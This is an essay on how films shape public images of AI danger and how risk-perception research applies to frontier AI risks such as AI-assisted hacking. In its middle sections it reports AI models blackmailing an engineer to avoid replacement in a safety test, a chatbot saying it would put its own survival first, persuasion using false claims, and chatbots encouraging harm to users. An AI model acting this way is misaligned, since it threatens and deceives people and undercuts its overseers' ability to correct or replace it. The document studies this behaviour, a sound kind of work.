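# Public images of AI danger and the communication of frontier AI risk

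## Images of AI danger and the terms needed to discuss them

A public image of AI danger is a widely shared picture of what a dangerous AI does, why, and how people would notice. Many of the best-known ones come from films. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the ship's computer, HAL 9000, refuses to open the doors for an astronaut outside and tells him why. In *Public Images of Artificial Intelligence*, an overview of how media portray AI, Weber (2025) considers it safe to assume that HAL and the android of the *Terminator* films have entered the collective memory of many societies. Films, headlines and conversation have made three images familiar: an AI that speaks with malice, one that manipulates people, and one that commands robots or weapons.

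Compare a language model that helps someone break into a company's network. The intruder pastes in an error message and gets an explanation. A script fails, and the model rewrites it. The tone is the one a student would get with a homework question, and the company under attack never sees the conversation. There is already some evidence of such use: Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cite security analyses, by the AI companies themselves, of criminals and state-associated groups using AI tools in cyber operations. A competing account of AI danger holds that practical help with hacking is an earlier and likelier harm than anything in the three familiar pictures. If that is right, people who expect danger to announce itself may be slow to recognise this kind, or to believe a warning about it. (They may also manage perfectly well. People can hold more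 than one picture at a time.)

### Basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do a wide variety of tasks, unlike a chess program. The boundary moves as the technology advances, so the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, defines the frontier by capability in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) and sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power. Its definition is wider than the usual one because it includes specialised models and the robots and vehicles that run on frontier models. Under this definition a robot can count as frontier AI, so the film image of AI as a robot is not necessarily wrong.

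An AI agent is a model that takes actions through software tools over many steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists creating files, acting on the web and delegating tasks to other agents as examples of actions that agents take with little or no human oversight. A chatbot that explains how attackers guess passwords becomes an agent when it is given access to a command line and tries passwords itself while its user sleeps.

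Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with AI than with the best means available without it. People often leave out this comparison. In a hypothetical example, 10 in 100 amateurs can break into a test network using search engines and free hacking tools, and 30 in 100 can do it when they also have a model. The uplift is 20 percentage points. A model that repeats an attack anyone could look up provides no uplift, however alarming its output is. Cyber-operational uplift is uplift in carrying out attacks, as opposed to knowing or talking about them. It can be hard to show that a model provides no uplift. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons.

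Risk communication is the exchange of information about hazards among lay people, technical experts and decision-makers, the three groups the psychologist Paul Slovic considered in *Perception of risk* (1987). It includes warning the public about hazards, and it also includes experts finding out what the public already believes.

### From an image to a response

If a film affects policy, it does so in several steps. People remember an image from a film, a headline or a real incident. That image affects their judgements about what could happen, how likely it is, who is responsible and what would help. Those judgements affect how they receive a warning.

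Two people who believe a warning that AI makes hacking easier will support different responses if they picture the danger differently. One thinks of HAL, a machine that turns on its owners. She holds the machine responsible and wants to know about the off switch. The other thinks of a burglar with a better crowbar. He blames the burglar, and perhaps the shop that sold the crowbar, and he wants stronger locks and some control over sales.

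Even people who work with AI have difficulty attributing responsibility for its effects on society. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) identified this as one of four recurrent difficulties, after analysing millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and interviewing AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. People coped by adopting frames, which are ready-made schemes of interpretation. One of the main disputes between frames was over whether an AI system is a passive tool, like the crowbar, or something closer to a humanlike mind, like HAL.

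The sequence from image to response is a simplification. Weber, drawing on the researchers Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, writes that stories could influence developers' goals, public acceptance, and regulation. He warns that particular influences will be hard to demonstrate because the causes and effects will form a network, in which stories influence technology and that technology then inspires new stories. The steps are still worth separating, since evidence for one is not evidence for the next. For example, a study showing that people who watch more science fiction hold different beliefs about AI would not show that they react differently to a warning.

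### Imagining, believing, worrying, ranking

Studies of public attitudes often fail to distinguish between four outcomes. A person can imagine a harm if she has some picture of how it would happen. She finds it plausible if she thinks it could happen. She may also worry about it. The harm is salient to her if she ranks it high enough among the problems that matter that it affects what she does or how she votes.

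The danger that a person pictures most vividly and fears most may not be the one they think most likely or most important. A hospital receptionist who has seen *The Terminator* can picture a robot soldier in detail, and the film kept her awake, but she does not think one will ever turn up. If she is told that a gang with an AI model could lock the hospital's patient records, she cannot picture it. She thinks it could well happen and worries about it a little, but ranks it far below the shortage of nurses. In a survey, she would name the robot if asked what frightened her, the locked records if asked what was likely to happen, and neither if asked for the hospital's most important problem.

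People can rank a danger highly and still not act on it. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) suggest a series of steps from the first signal of a danger to a response, with forming an intention and acting on it as separate steps.

### Availability

The availability heuristic is a mental shortcut by which people judge how common or likely something is from how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, explored it in ten studies. In one, they asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five appear more often as the third letter, but most people chose the first for each, and the median guess was that the letter appeared there twice as often. Words that begin with K are easier to think of than words with K as the third letter,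 so people judged them to be more common.

The shortcut usually works because common things are generally easier to recall. It fails when something other than frequency makes an example memorable. The essay *Availability*, on Read the Sequences, describes a 1978 experiment by Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues in which people thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease and that homicide was more common than suicide. Disease actually killed about sixteen times as many people as accidents, and suicide was twice as common as homicide. The essay's suggested explanation is that people talk about murders more.

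Nobody remembers real robot uprisings, so recalling past cases cannot explain much about how people judge AI danger. At the end of their paper, Tversky and Kahneman suggest that when an event seems unique, people construct a story that leads to it from the present. They then judge how likely the event is by how plausible the story seems, or by how hard it is to produce one. A film supplies a complete story. Tversky and Kahneman write that many readers must have noticed that an accidental nuclear war seems more likely after they see a film that vividly portrays one. This passage bears most directly on AI and film, but it appeals to everyday experience, and none of the paper's ten studies tested it. In their related example, seeing an overturned car by the roadside makes an accident seem more likely only temporarily.

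So availability predicts that the vivid robot will seem likelier than it is, at least for a while, and that the invisible intrusion will seem less likely than it is. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) write in a companion paper, *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, that people may grossly underestimate a risk if its dangers are difficult to conceive or do not come to mind. The robot may make this worse, because one compelling story can keep people from imagining others that end differently. Past experience does not help much either. Tversky and Kahneman quote a study of flood plains by Kates, who found that recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses that managers thought worth their concern. Someone whose only experience of hacking is a replaced bank card may likewise not worry about losses much larger than that.

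A different bias, which Tversky and Kahneman trace to people adjusting too little from a starting number, points the same way. In one experiment, most people preferred to bet on drawing a red marble seven times running from a bag that was 90% red (probability 0.48) over drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red (0.50). Most also preferred that single draw over getting at least one red in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red (0.52). People overestimate the chance that every event in a series will happen and underestimate the chance that at least one will. A robot uprising is an event of the first kind because it requires many steps to succeed. A break-in to a company network is closer to the second kind, since one reused password among thousands may be enough to let an intruder in, though the fit is imperfect because the intruder still has several stages to get through once inside.

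### Dread and unfamiliarity

Availability affects how likely people think a hazard is. Slovic's *Perception of risk* covers a broader set of judgements, those people make when asked to characterise and evaluate hazardous activities and technologies. Death rates explain only part of these judgements. People also care whether a hazard could kill many at once, whether they chose to be exposed to it and whether they can do anything about it. The feeling that goes with catastrophic, uncontrollable hazards is usually called dread. Unfamiliarity is a separate factor that applies to hazards that are new, poorly understood or impossible to see. Neither dread nor concern about unfamiliar hazards is necessarily a mistake. Kasperson and colleagues point out that some apparent public bias is a legitimate response to features of a risk that technical estimates leave out.

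The robot should score high on dread, since its story involves mass death and nobody has a say in it. Its unfamiliarity is harder to judge because the machine is new but everyone already knows the character. The intrusion, by contrast, should score low on dread unless the target is something like a hospital or a power grid, since victims of most break-ins lose money and records but nobody dies. But an intrusion is also invisible and hard to understand, and Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, a guide to what makes risks frightening, says each of these qualities makes people fear a risk more.

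That looks like a contradiction, because availability predicts that people will underrate the invisible danger, while unfamiliarity predicts that they will fear it more. Timing probably explains some of the difference, since people can fear a hazard's invisibility only once they have learned of the hazard. It does not explain the response to radon, an invisible radioactive gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer. Those traits ought to make radon terrifying, yet Kasperson and colleagues list it, along with smoking and driving without a seat belt, among well-documented hazards in which the public takes relatively little interest.

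### Social amplification

Kasperson and colleagues looked beyond the individual mind to explain why risks that experts consider minor sometimes cause enormous public concern, while serious ones cause little. They wrote that the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor was unlikely to kill anyone through radiation, yet it led to stricter rules, more opposition to nuclear power and reduced operation of reactors around the world. They proposed that information about a danger passes through a series of "stations", including scientists, news media, campaign groups, public agencies and circles of friends. Each station strengthens some signals and weakens others before passing on what is in effect a new message. They call the result social amplification when concern grows along the way and attenuation when it shrinks.

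Which of these happens depends partly on how much information there is, whether experts dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what symbols are attached to it. During the Three Mile Island accident, for example, there was a dramatic report that a hydrogen bubble might blow the head off the reactor within two days. Nuclear power is also associated with the mushroom cloud. The authors thought that adding or removing symbols may be the most powerful single way to strengthen or weaken a message.

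Robots are already dramatic and symbolic, so the framework predicts that stories about them will gain force at each station that relays them. An intrusion offers little drama and has no agreed symbol, so unless someone draws attention to it, it should attract little public concern, as radon has.

There is reason for caution about these predictions, because the authors describe their proposal as a fledgling framework and leave open whether a theory built on it could forecast public reactions at all. A framework that allows for both amplification and attenuation can also accommodate nearly any reaction after the event. Its most usable part is probably "signal value", an idea taken from Slovic: the seriousness of an event depends partly on what people think it portends. A train wreck may kill many people and cause little wider disturbance, because everyone understands trains. A small accident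 in a reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause an uproar if people read it as a sign that nobody understands the risk or has it under control. An AI-assisted intrusion could produce either reaction. If the first reports treat it as one more data breach, the public will have forgotten it within a month or so. If they present it as evidence that the developers cannot control what they have built, the same intrusion, with the same losses, could cause an uproar.

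## Hostile speech, manipulation and physical control as signs of dangerous AI

People can treat an event as a warning only if it looks like the warnings they expect. In the three familiar images, an AI shows that it is dangerous by making threats, charming people or taking control of a weapon. Real AI systems have now done versions of all three, so we can check how well each one indicates danger.

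### Hostile speech

Hostile speech means an AI's threats, insults or declarations of ill will, when people take them as a sign of danger. The clearest example in fiction is probably AM, the computer in Harlan Ellison's story *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* (1967). AM has killed everyone on Earth except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture. It acts alone and out of hatred, and it tells its victims at length how much it hates them.

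HAL 9000 is far more famous but fits the image badly. As skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out, HAL turns on the crew in *2001* because they discuss shutting it down, which it sees as a danger to the mission. HAL does not hate anyone. It apologises when it refuses to open the doors, and its voice stays courteous while it kills people. The audience finds this courtesy frightening only after seeing what HAL does.

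Real chatbots have been much ruder than HAL. Microsoft released one called Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and shut it down 16 hours later, after it posted many inflammatory messages. Microsoft blamed trolls. Tay based its replies on its exchanges with users, and some users had worked out how to get it to say what they wanted.

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. In long conversations the chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney, the project's internal code name, and took on a different personality. It told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. It told a student who had published its hidden instructions that it would probably choose its own survival over his. Microsoft said very long conversations confused the model, and limited each conversation to five turns.

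In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler in public posts and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and said that a change to the code supplying Grok's instructions had led the chatbot to echo users' extremist posts.

A chatbot's antisemitic posts on a large social network are harmful in themselves, but they are very weak evidence of what else the system can do. Tay was primitive even for its time, while xAI released Grok 4, then one of the strongest models available, the day after Grok's worst posts. The companies blamed trolls, overlong conversations and bad instructions, all of which can affect both weak and strong models.

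A sign is good evidence of danger only if it turns up more often in dangerous systems than in safe ones. Suppose that 10 chatbots out of 100 could help a criminal through a serious break-in, and that 2 of those 10 have had a hostile outburst in public. If 18 of the other 90 have had one too, the rate is 20% in both groups. Someone who hears about an outburst then knows no more than before about whether that chatbot could help the criminal. (The numbers are invented. Nobody seems to have collected the real ones.)

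Hostile words are also poor evidence of intent, since a model will write a villain's lines for any user who asks. Edwards (2025), in *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?*, gives the example of Gandalf saying "ouch" in a book, which leads readers to imagine his pain although nobody is in pain.

Polite speech is also poor evidence that a model is safe. Developers train their models to be polite, so politeness mostly shows that this part of the training worked, and a model will probably remain polite while helping an intruder repair a script.

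### The blackmail test

Edwards describes a test that Anthropic published in 2025, in which researchers told the company's model Claude Opus 4 that a newer model would replace it. They also gave it fictional emails revealing that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair, and instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs.

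Edwards thinks it is a mistake to read the model's blackmail as a machine fighting for its life. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation that the scenario left the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. The set-up resembled a corporate thriller, and a system that works by continuing text plausibly will continue it the way thrillers usually go. Edwards writes that when a self-propelled lawnmower runs over someone's foot, we do not say that it decided to. Joseph Howley, a classicist at Columbia University, said more harshly that a role-playing system responding exactly as prompted had given Anthropic the breathless coverage it hoped for.

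I would not use the 84% to estimate how often a model blackmails people in ordinary use, and neither should anyone else.

The researchers had designed the scenario to bring the behaviour out, but the result still mattered because an AI agent with an email account can send a threat that would otherwise remain text in a chat window. The engineer who receives it has the same problem whether or not the model meant anything by it. Edwards accepts that a system does not have to be evil to do harm, and he wants models that behave this way kept in the lab and out of hospitals.

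The test also exposed a fault that Anthropic could repair. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced the blackmail mainly to a gap in Claude's safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversation, which worked well enough while people mostly chatted with the models but did not prepare them to use tools and act on their own. Anthropic could therefore infer little from the model's politeness in conversation about how it would behave as an agent.

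The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards no longer blackmail anyone in the test. For Haiku 4.5, this is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because Anthropic trained it on invented scenarios much like the test. Sonnet 4.5, a slightly earlier model, had the same training. Kutasov and colleagues found that it hardly ever blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Training carried over better when it used a small set of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. This set matched the results of a set of imitation tests 28 times its size, and the model trained on it also did better on a broader assessment.

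### Whether models imitate stories about hostile AI

The blackmail scenario's resemblance to science fiction raises the possibility that stories about evil AI help to cause similar behavior in real systems. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which includes plenty about HAL and Skynet. Developers later train it to behave as an assistant. Kutasov and colleagues think that when this later training does not cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned earlier about how AIs behave, and that it most likely learned this from science fiction. The news site Ars Technica reported their work in May 2026 under the headline *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*, which omits the "most likely".

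They have some evidence. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as though the safety training had affected only the Claude character and not the underlying model. Training on documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with invented stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These were experimental models, so the 65% is not comparable with the 84% for Claude Opus 4. The reduction also doesn't show what caused the blackmail in the first place.

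Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the cause more directly by training small models from scratch on text with different content about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI, including characters like HAL. For two more, they added invented documents (research papers, news stories, science fiction, film plots) that made up about 1% of the text. One of these models got documents about AIs that behave badly, and the other got documents about AIs that behave well. They then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with a choice between two actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The added documents dealt with only some of the scenarios.

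| Training text | Bad choices, scenarios the added documents dealt with | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

What models read about AI clearly affects these choices. The evidence against films in particular is thin, because the filter removed factual discussion along with fiction. Adding more bad examples raised the rate of misbehaviour by only six percentage points, and only in the scenarios the documents covered. Once every model had gone through the same assistant training, the one given extra bad examples misbehaved less than the one given ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct. Good examples had a much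 larger effect than bad ones.

The experiment had models far weaker than current ones pick between two written options, so it cannot settle what happened with Claude. Nonfiction is another possible cause. Edwards mentions an early version of Claude Opus 4 that imitated the deceptive behaviour described in a published research paper.

### Manipulation

Manipulation means an AI changing what someone believes or does by deceit or emotional pressure. In the film *Ex Machina* (2014), a technology magnate invites a young programmer, Caleb, to judge whether a robot called Ava has a mind. In private conversations, Ava flirts with Caleb, warns him not to trust his host and persuades him to help her escape, then leaves him locked in the building. Her apparent affection is the warning sign, but Caleb never sees it as a threat.

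In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI persuades people better than a skilled human does, and whether it uses Ava's methods to do so. The team came mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

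In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, and the researchers measured each persuader's effect as how much more ratings shifted than in the control group.

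Ordinary people recruited online managed 4.7 points, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants managed 7.2. The strongest opponents, 56 elite debaters including four world champions, managed 8.3. The researchers let the debaters choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of preparation and offered a top prize of £1,000. The AI systems beat them by 4.6 points.

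Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They still lost to the AI by 4.1 points. None of the 275 people who argued in these first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

The AI seems to have been more persuasive mostly because it said more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. It then made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and across all the groups the number of claims correlated closely with how much people's views changed.

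Human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or sympathetic listening did no better than those who led with information, whereas in *Ex Machina* Ava wins Caleb over through personal connection. Research is divided on whether tailoring a message to its target, as Ava also does, makes it more persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier work, including one study that found messages fitted to a person's psychological profile significantly more persuasive and a large set of experiments that found only small effects from personalisation.

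Winning an argument with facts is not manipulation, but some of the claims were false and the participants could not tell. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their feeling that the other party had lied, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. This should worry anyone who relies on noticing when a machine is deceiving them.

The last experiment measured donations rather than opinions. Eighteen professional fundraisers, from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, competed with an AI to get people to donate from a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised an extra 21.3p per person and the fundraisers 6.6p.

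Most of the effect on opinions faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation. The participants had signed up for paid research and were talking to strangers by text, typically for about 14 minutes. A friend, or a salesman talking to them in person, might be more persuasive than the debaters were.

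The experiments also did not reproduce Ava's motive. Hackenburg and colleagues chose the position and told the AI to argue for it, just as a political campaign or a fraudster could. They mention that an AI with its own aims might use persuasion on the people who oversee it, but they did not test this.

### Deaths that lawsuits link to chatbots

A growing number of lawsuits involve people who confided in a chatbot. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from telling his parents. OpenAI replies that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years and that he misused the product. The company also concedes that its safeguards can deteriorate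 in long conversations.

The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, make similar claims in LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). They say he began by asking ChatGPT whether Stoicism was a cult, and that over three months it steered him towards nihilism and reinforced troubling ideas about death. Twenty-three days before he died, he asked it directly about ending his life, and they allege that it alerted nobody. According to the family, police investigators identified these conversations as a contributing factor. Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the groups representing them, announced the suit in October 2026 along with two others that allege harm to mental health.

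Not all the cases involve suicide. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing her medication and encouraged her to hide it from her doctors. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the case involved an older version of ChatGPT and that it is no substitute for medical care. Eight American states have also sued, alleging that ChatGPT harmed users, including teenagers.

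The chat logs are the firmest evidence in these cases because they can show what the chatbot wrote. The courts must decide whether its words contributed to a death and whether the company was negligent. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed a lawsuit to proceed against another company, Character.AI, over the death of a 14-year-old boy in Florida. Her ruling did not establish that the chatbot had caused his death.

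It will be difficult to prove that a chatbot caused a suicide. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so some will confide in one before a suicide that would have happened anyway. But if chatbots pushed even a tiny fraction of these users to suicide, many people would die.

None of these claims depends on the chatbot wanting anything. For example, a mother in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. Chatbots often affirm what users tell them, including delusions, and a person in distress may feel understood as a result.

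The closest real counterpart to Ava may be "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot that exchanged romantic messages with Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man who had begun to have episodes of confusion. It told him repeatedly that it was real and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he fell while hurrying to catch a train to meet it, and died of his injuries. Unlike Ava, the chatbot did not deceive him as part of a plan, and it had nothing to gain from the visit.

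### Physical control

Physical control means an AI commanding robots, weapons or infrastructure. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the American government hands its nuclear missiles to a computer so that no human can start a war by mistake. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart, demands a connection to it and launches a missile when the two governments cut the link. It then announces that it will rule humanity for humanity's own good. Skynet, in the *Terminator* films, is also a defence computer that turns its weapons on people, but most viewers probably remember the android it sends back in time, played by Arnold Schwarzenegger.

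People who worry about AI have argued for years over whether to reject the Terminator as an image of the danger. The journalist Kelsey Piper said on a podcast in 2021 that AI risk does not look much like *Terminator*, and that stories about robots with "a deep loathing for humanity" had made the subject seem ridiculous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn of catastrophe from AI, complained in 2018 about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article. He said that nobody sensible expects computers to turn spiteful for no reason.

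skluug replies that no such spite exists in the films. In the first, a character explains that the defence computers came to see all people as a threat. In the second, Skynet fights back after its operators panic and try to pull the plug. This is close to an idea that researchers call instrumental convergence: an AI will usually be better able to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is, if nobody switches it off, so very different goals can lead to the same resistance. skluug suspects that the critics are thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a program does make a speech comparing humanity to a plague.

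Avoiding comparisons with *Terminator* can also cause mistakes. In an article arguing that an AI disaster would be creepier than *Terminator*, the journalist Dylan Matthews described a scenario by the researcher Paul Christiano in which AI systems seek influence. Matthews took this to mean influence over people's minds. Christiano replied that control of the military was a central example of the influence he meant.

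Readers of the essay raised a better objection, which was that the films teach people to look for the danger in androids. The essay's author later conceded that this was the most glaring hole in the argument. Readers also pointed out that the films are largely about humans beating machines in physical fights, which a much more intelligent opponent would probably avoid. The defenders are right about Skynet's motive, but the films explain it in a few lines of dialogue and spend most of their remaining time on the androids and fights that the critics describe.

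Piper's preferred comparison was with Philip Morris, the cigarette company. It avoids the image of an android, but it also gives listeners little to picture, as the essay's author complained. Determining which comparison works better on an audience requires experiments rather than rereading the script.

Humanoid robots, autonomous weapons and infrastructure also pose different problems in reality. A humanoid robot has to walk, see and grasp things before it can threaten anybody, and people can see it coming. An autonomous weapon doesn't need a humanlike body. *Apocalypse Delayed*, Curtin's textbook chapter on *Terminator 2*, quotes a definition of such weapons as ones that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. A weapon could meet that definition with very modest intelligence. It would serve the army's purposes, and the people who built and deployed it would be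 responsible for what it did.

Curtin argues that *Terminator 2* has made it harder for experts to give a grounded account of AI. Curtin cites a panel at the California Institute of Technology where the computer scientist Yisong Yue called many of the ways AI kills people in films "completely ludicrous". But Curtin also finds real parallels in the drones over Gaza and Ukraine. When Israel released footage of the killing of one of its main enemies, a viewer commented that it was like a scene from *The Terminator*. The likeness is partly superficial, since many drones have a human pilot and a video does not show who or what chose the target.

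An AI doesn't need a body to control infrastructure. The fictional AIs Colossus and Skynet control it because governments connected them to it and put them in charge, and a real operator could make the same mistake with a power grid. An AI that nobody had put in charge would have to break in through the network, as AI agents did at several companies in 2026.

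## How fiction and pictures affect expectations and policy

*The Terminator* is a poor guide to how an AI would get into a power grid, but that does little harm if nobody relies on it for that. People may mention the film as shorthand because everyone knows roughly what they mean. In that case, the familiar images give people vocabulary without changing their opinions. The images could also make some futures easier to picture than others, or change what people support. Researchers have looked for these effects in the public, and there are some well-known stories about such effects on presidents.

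### What students imagine and what they expect

Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, come closest to separating these possibilities. They interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest, 30 before ChatGPT came out (October 2021 to April 2022) and 30 after (October 2024 to February 2025). The students were aged 19 to 23, and the researchers excluded anyone who studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics or who worked in IT. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction.

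The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad future and a very good future with AI and robots, without worrying about whether either was likely. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the student expected to happen.

Students easily imagined bad futures, and many thought of *Terminator* first. One described everything in flames and a civil war against robots, then added that this was probably from a film whose title he had forgotten. About a third used a title as shorthand (one student just answered "Like the Matrix!") and left the interviewer to fill in the rest.

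Students described good futures more briefly and vaguely than bad ones. They mentioned better healthcare, houses that respond to voice commands and robots that wash the dishes, and could think of hardly any films to draw on. More than half said the bad future was easier to talk about.

Science fiction came up without prompting in 50 of the 60 interviews. Eight students said it had not influenced them, and seven of them had brought it up themselves. Another student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

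Few of the students believed the films, however. Two thought science fiction highly realistic and six thought it entirely unrealistic. Most of the others thought it exaggerated a problem that could be real, and they put the extreme versions 100 or 200 years away. A few found the films so gloomy that they became more positive about AI.

Vicsek and Pinter point out that people may dismiss a real concern because it resembles a film plot. This could happen to a report that AI agents have broken into a company. The usual complaint about science fiction is almost the opposite, that it frightens people.

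Students in the second wave relied less on films and more on their own experience with ChatGPT and similar tools. They talked about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. Some thought that using the tools had exposed the films' exaggerations, while others wondered what might follow if a chatbot could already talk this fluently. Hacking does not appear among the themes that Vicsek and Pinter report from either wave. (The interviewers asked about robots and AI together, which may have encouraged answers about robots.)

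The sample is small, and Vicsek and Pinter say that its results can't be generalised statistically. Young, educated people may be less afraid of AI than others, and these students have probably seen more dystopian stories than their grandparents. The two waves also involved different students, so ChatGPT may not explain all the change.

A larger difficulty is that the interviews do not show what the students would have thought about AI without the films they used to discuss it. Bad futures may be easier to describe simply because trouble makes a better story, as one student suggested.

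### Experiments with labels and pictures

An experiment can identify causes because participants are randomly assigned what they see. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, ran one on autonomous weapons, which campaigners call "killer robots". They published it in 2018 as *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* and summarised it for the website Good Authority.

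Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of autonomous weapons and which hit films and series they had seen from a list that included several featuring killer robots. Half of the sample answered the film questions first, so that they would have the films in mind when they gave their opinions. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" affected people's opinions.

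Neither the name nor the reminder had a significant effect across the whole sample. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and even more so if the film questions came first, but this held only for the most dedicated viewers. The summary describes the effect among these fans as strong but doesn't give its size. Few people mentioned science fiction when explaining their fears in their own words. Carpenter had also found in an earlier survey that support for a ban was the same whether or not the question used the words "killer robots".

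Although giving autonomous weapons a frightening name did not change people's answers, support rose when the political scientist Michael Horowitz presented the weapons as more necessary, as he reports in Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016).

The result for science fiction fans calls for caution because they chose to watch the films and may differ from other people in ways that also affect their views on weapons. The extra opposition among fans who got the film questions first is better evidence because the question order was random, but a difference that appears only in a small subgroup is also more likely to be due to chance. Heavy viewing does not always go with opposition to technology, either. Brewer and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who consumed more science fiction were more supportive of AI.

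Experiments of this kind also cannot measure the long-term effect of the Terminator films, because there is no control group of people who have lived without them. By 2018 Americans had known of the Terminator for 34 years, and a survey question could only remind them of it. If the films had made everyone slightly more afraid of armed machines decades earlier, both halves of the sample would have been equally afraid and the experiment would have found no effect. Paul Scharre, who wrote a book on autonomous weapons, wonders in a passage quoted by ICDS (2018) whether people would fear these machines at all if James Cameron had never made the films.

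Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested pictures as well as words, and asked about AI in general. Their online survey of 1,936 American adults, a nationally representative sample, ran from 17 to 27 March 2020. Everyone read a short definition of AI. Chance then assigned each person to one of four texts:

- no further text
- a hopeful sentence, which said that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems
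- an alarming sentence, which said that AI brings many dangers and could end humanity
- both sentences, in random order

Participants were also randomly assigned to one of four groups. One group saw an Amazon Echo speaker and the Siri logo, another saw two friendly-looking commercial robots, a third saw a Terminator, the Skynet logo and Ultron, the murderous AI from an *Avengers* film, and the fourth saw no pictures. This made 16 combinations, with about 120 people in each.

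Participants then said how much they supported developing AI, spending public money on AI research, and banning AI altogether. The researchers reverse-scored the answers on banning and averaged all three into a score from 0 to 4, where 2 is neutral.

| Text | Average support for AI (0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| Hopeful sentence | 2.59 |
| Both sentences | 2.55 |
| No further text | 2.50 |
| Alarming sentence | 2.41 |

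The only statistically significant difference in support was between people who read the hopeful sentence and people who read the alarming one, and it was small (0.17 standard deviations). If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who read the hopeful sentence would be more supportive about 55% of the time.

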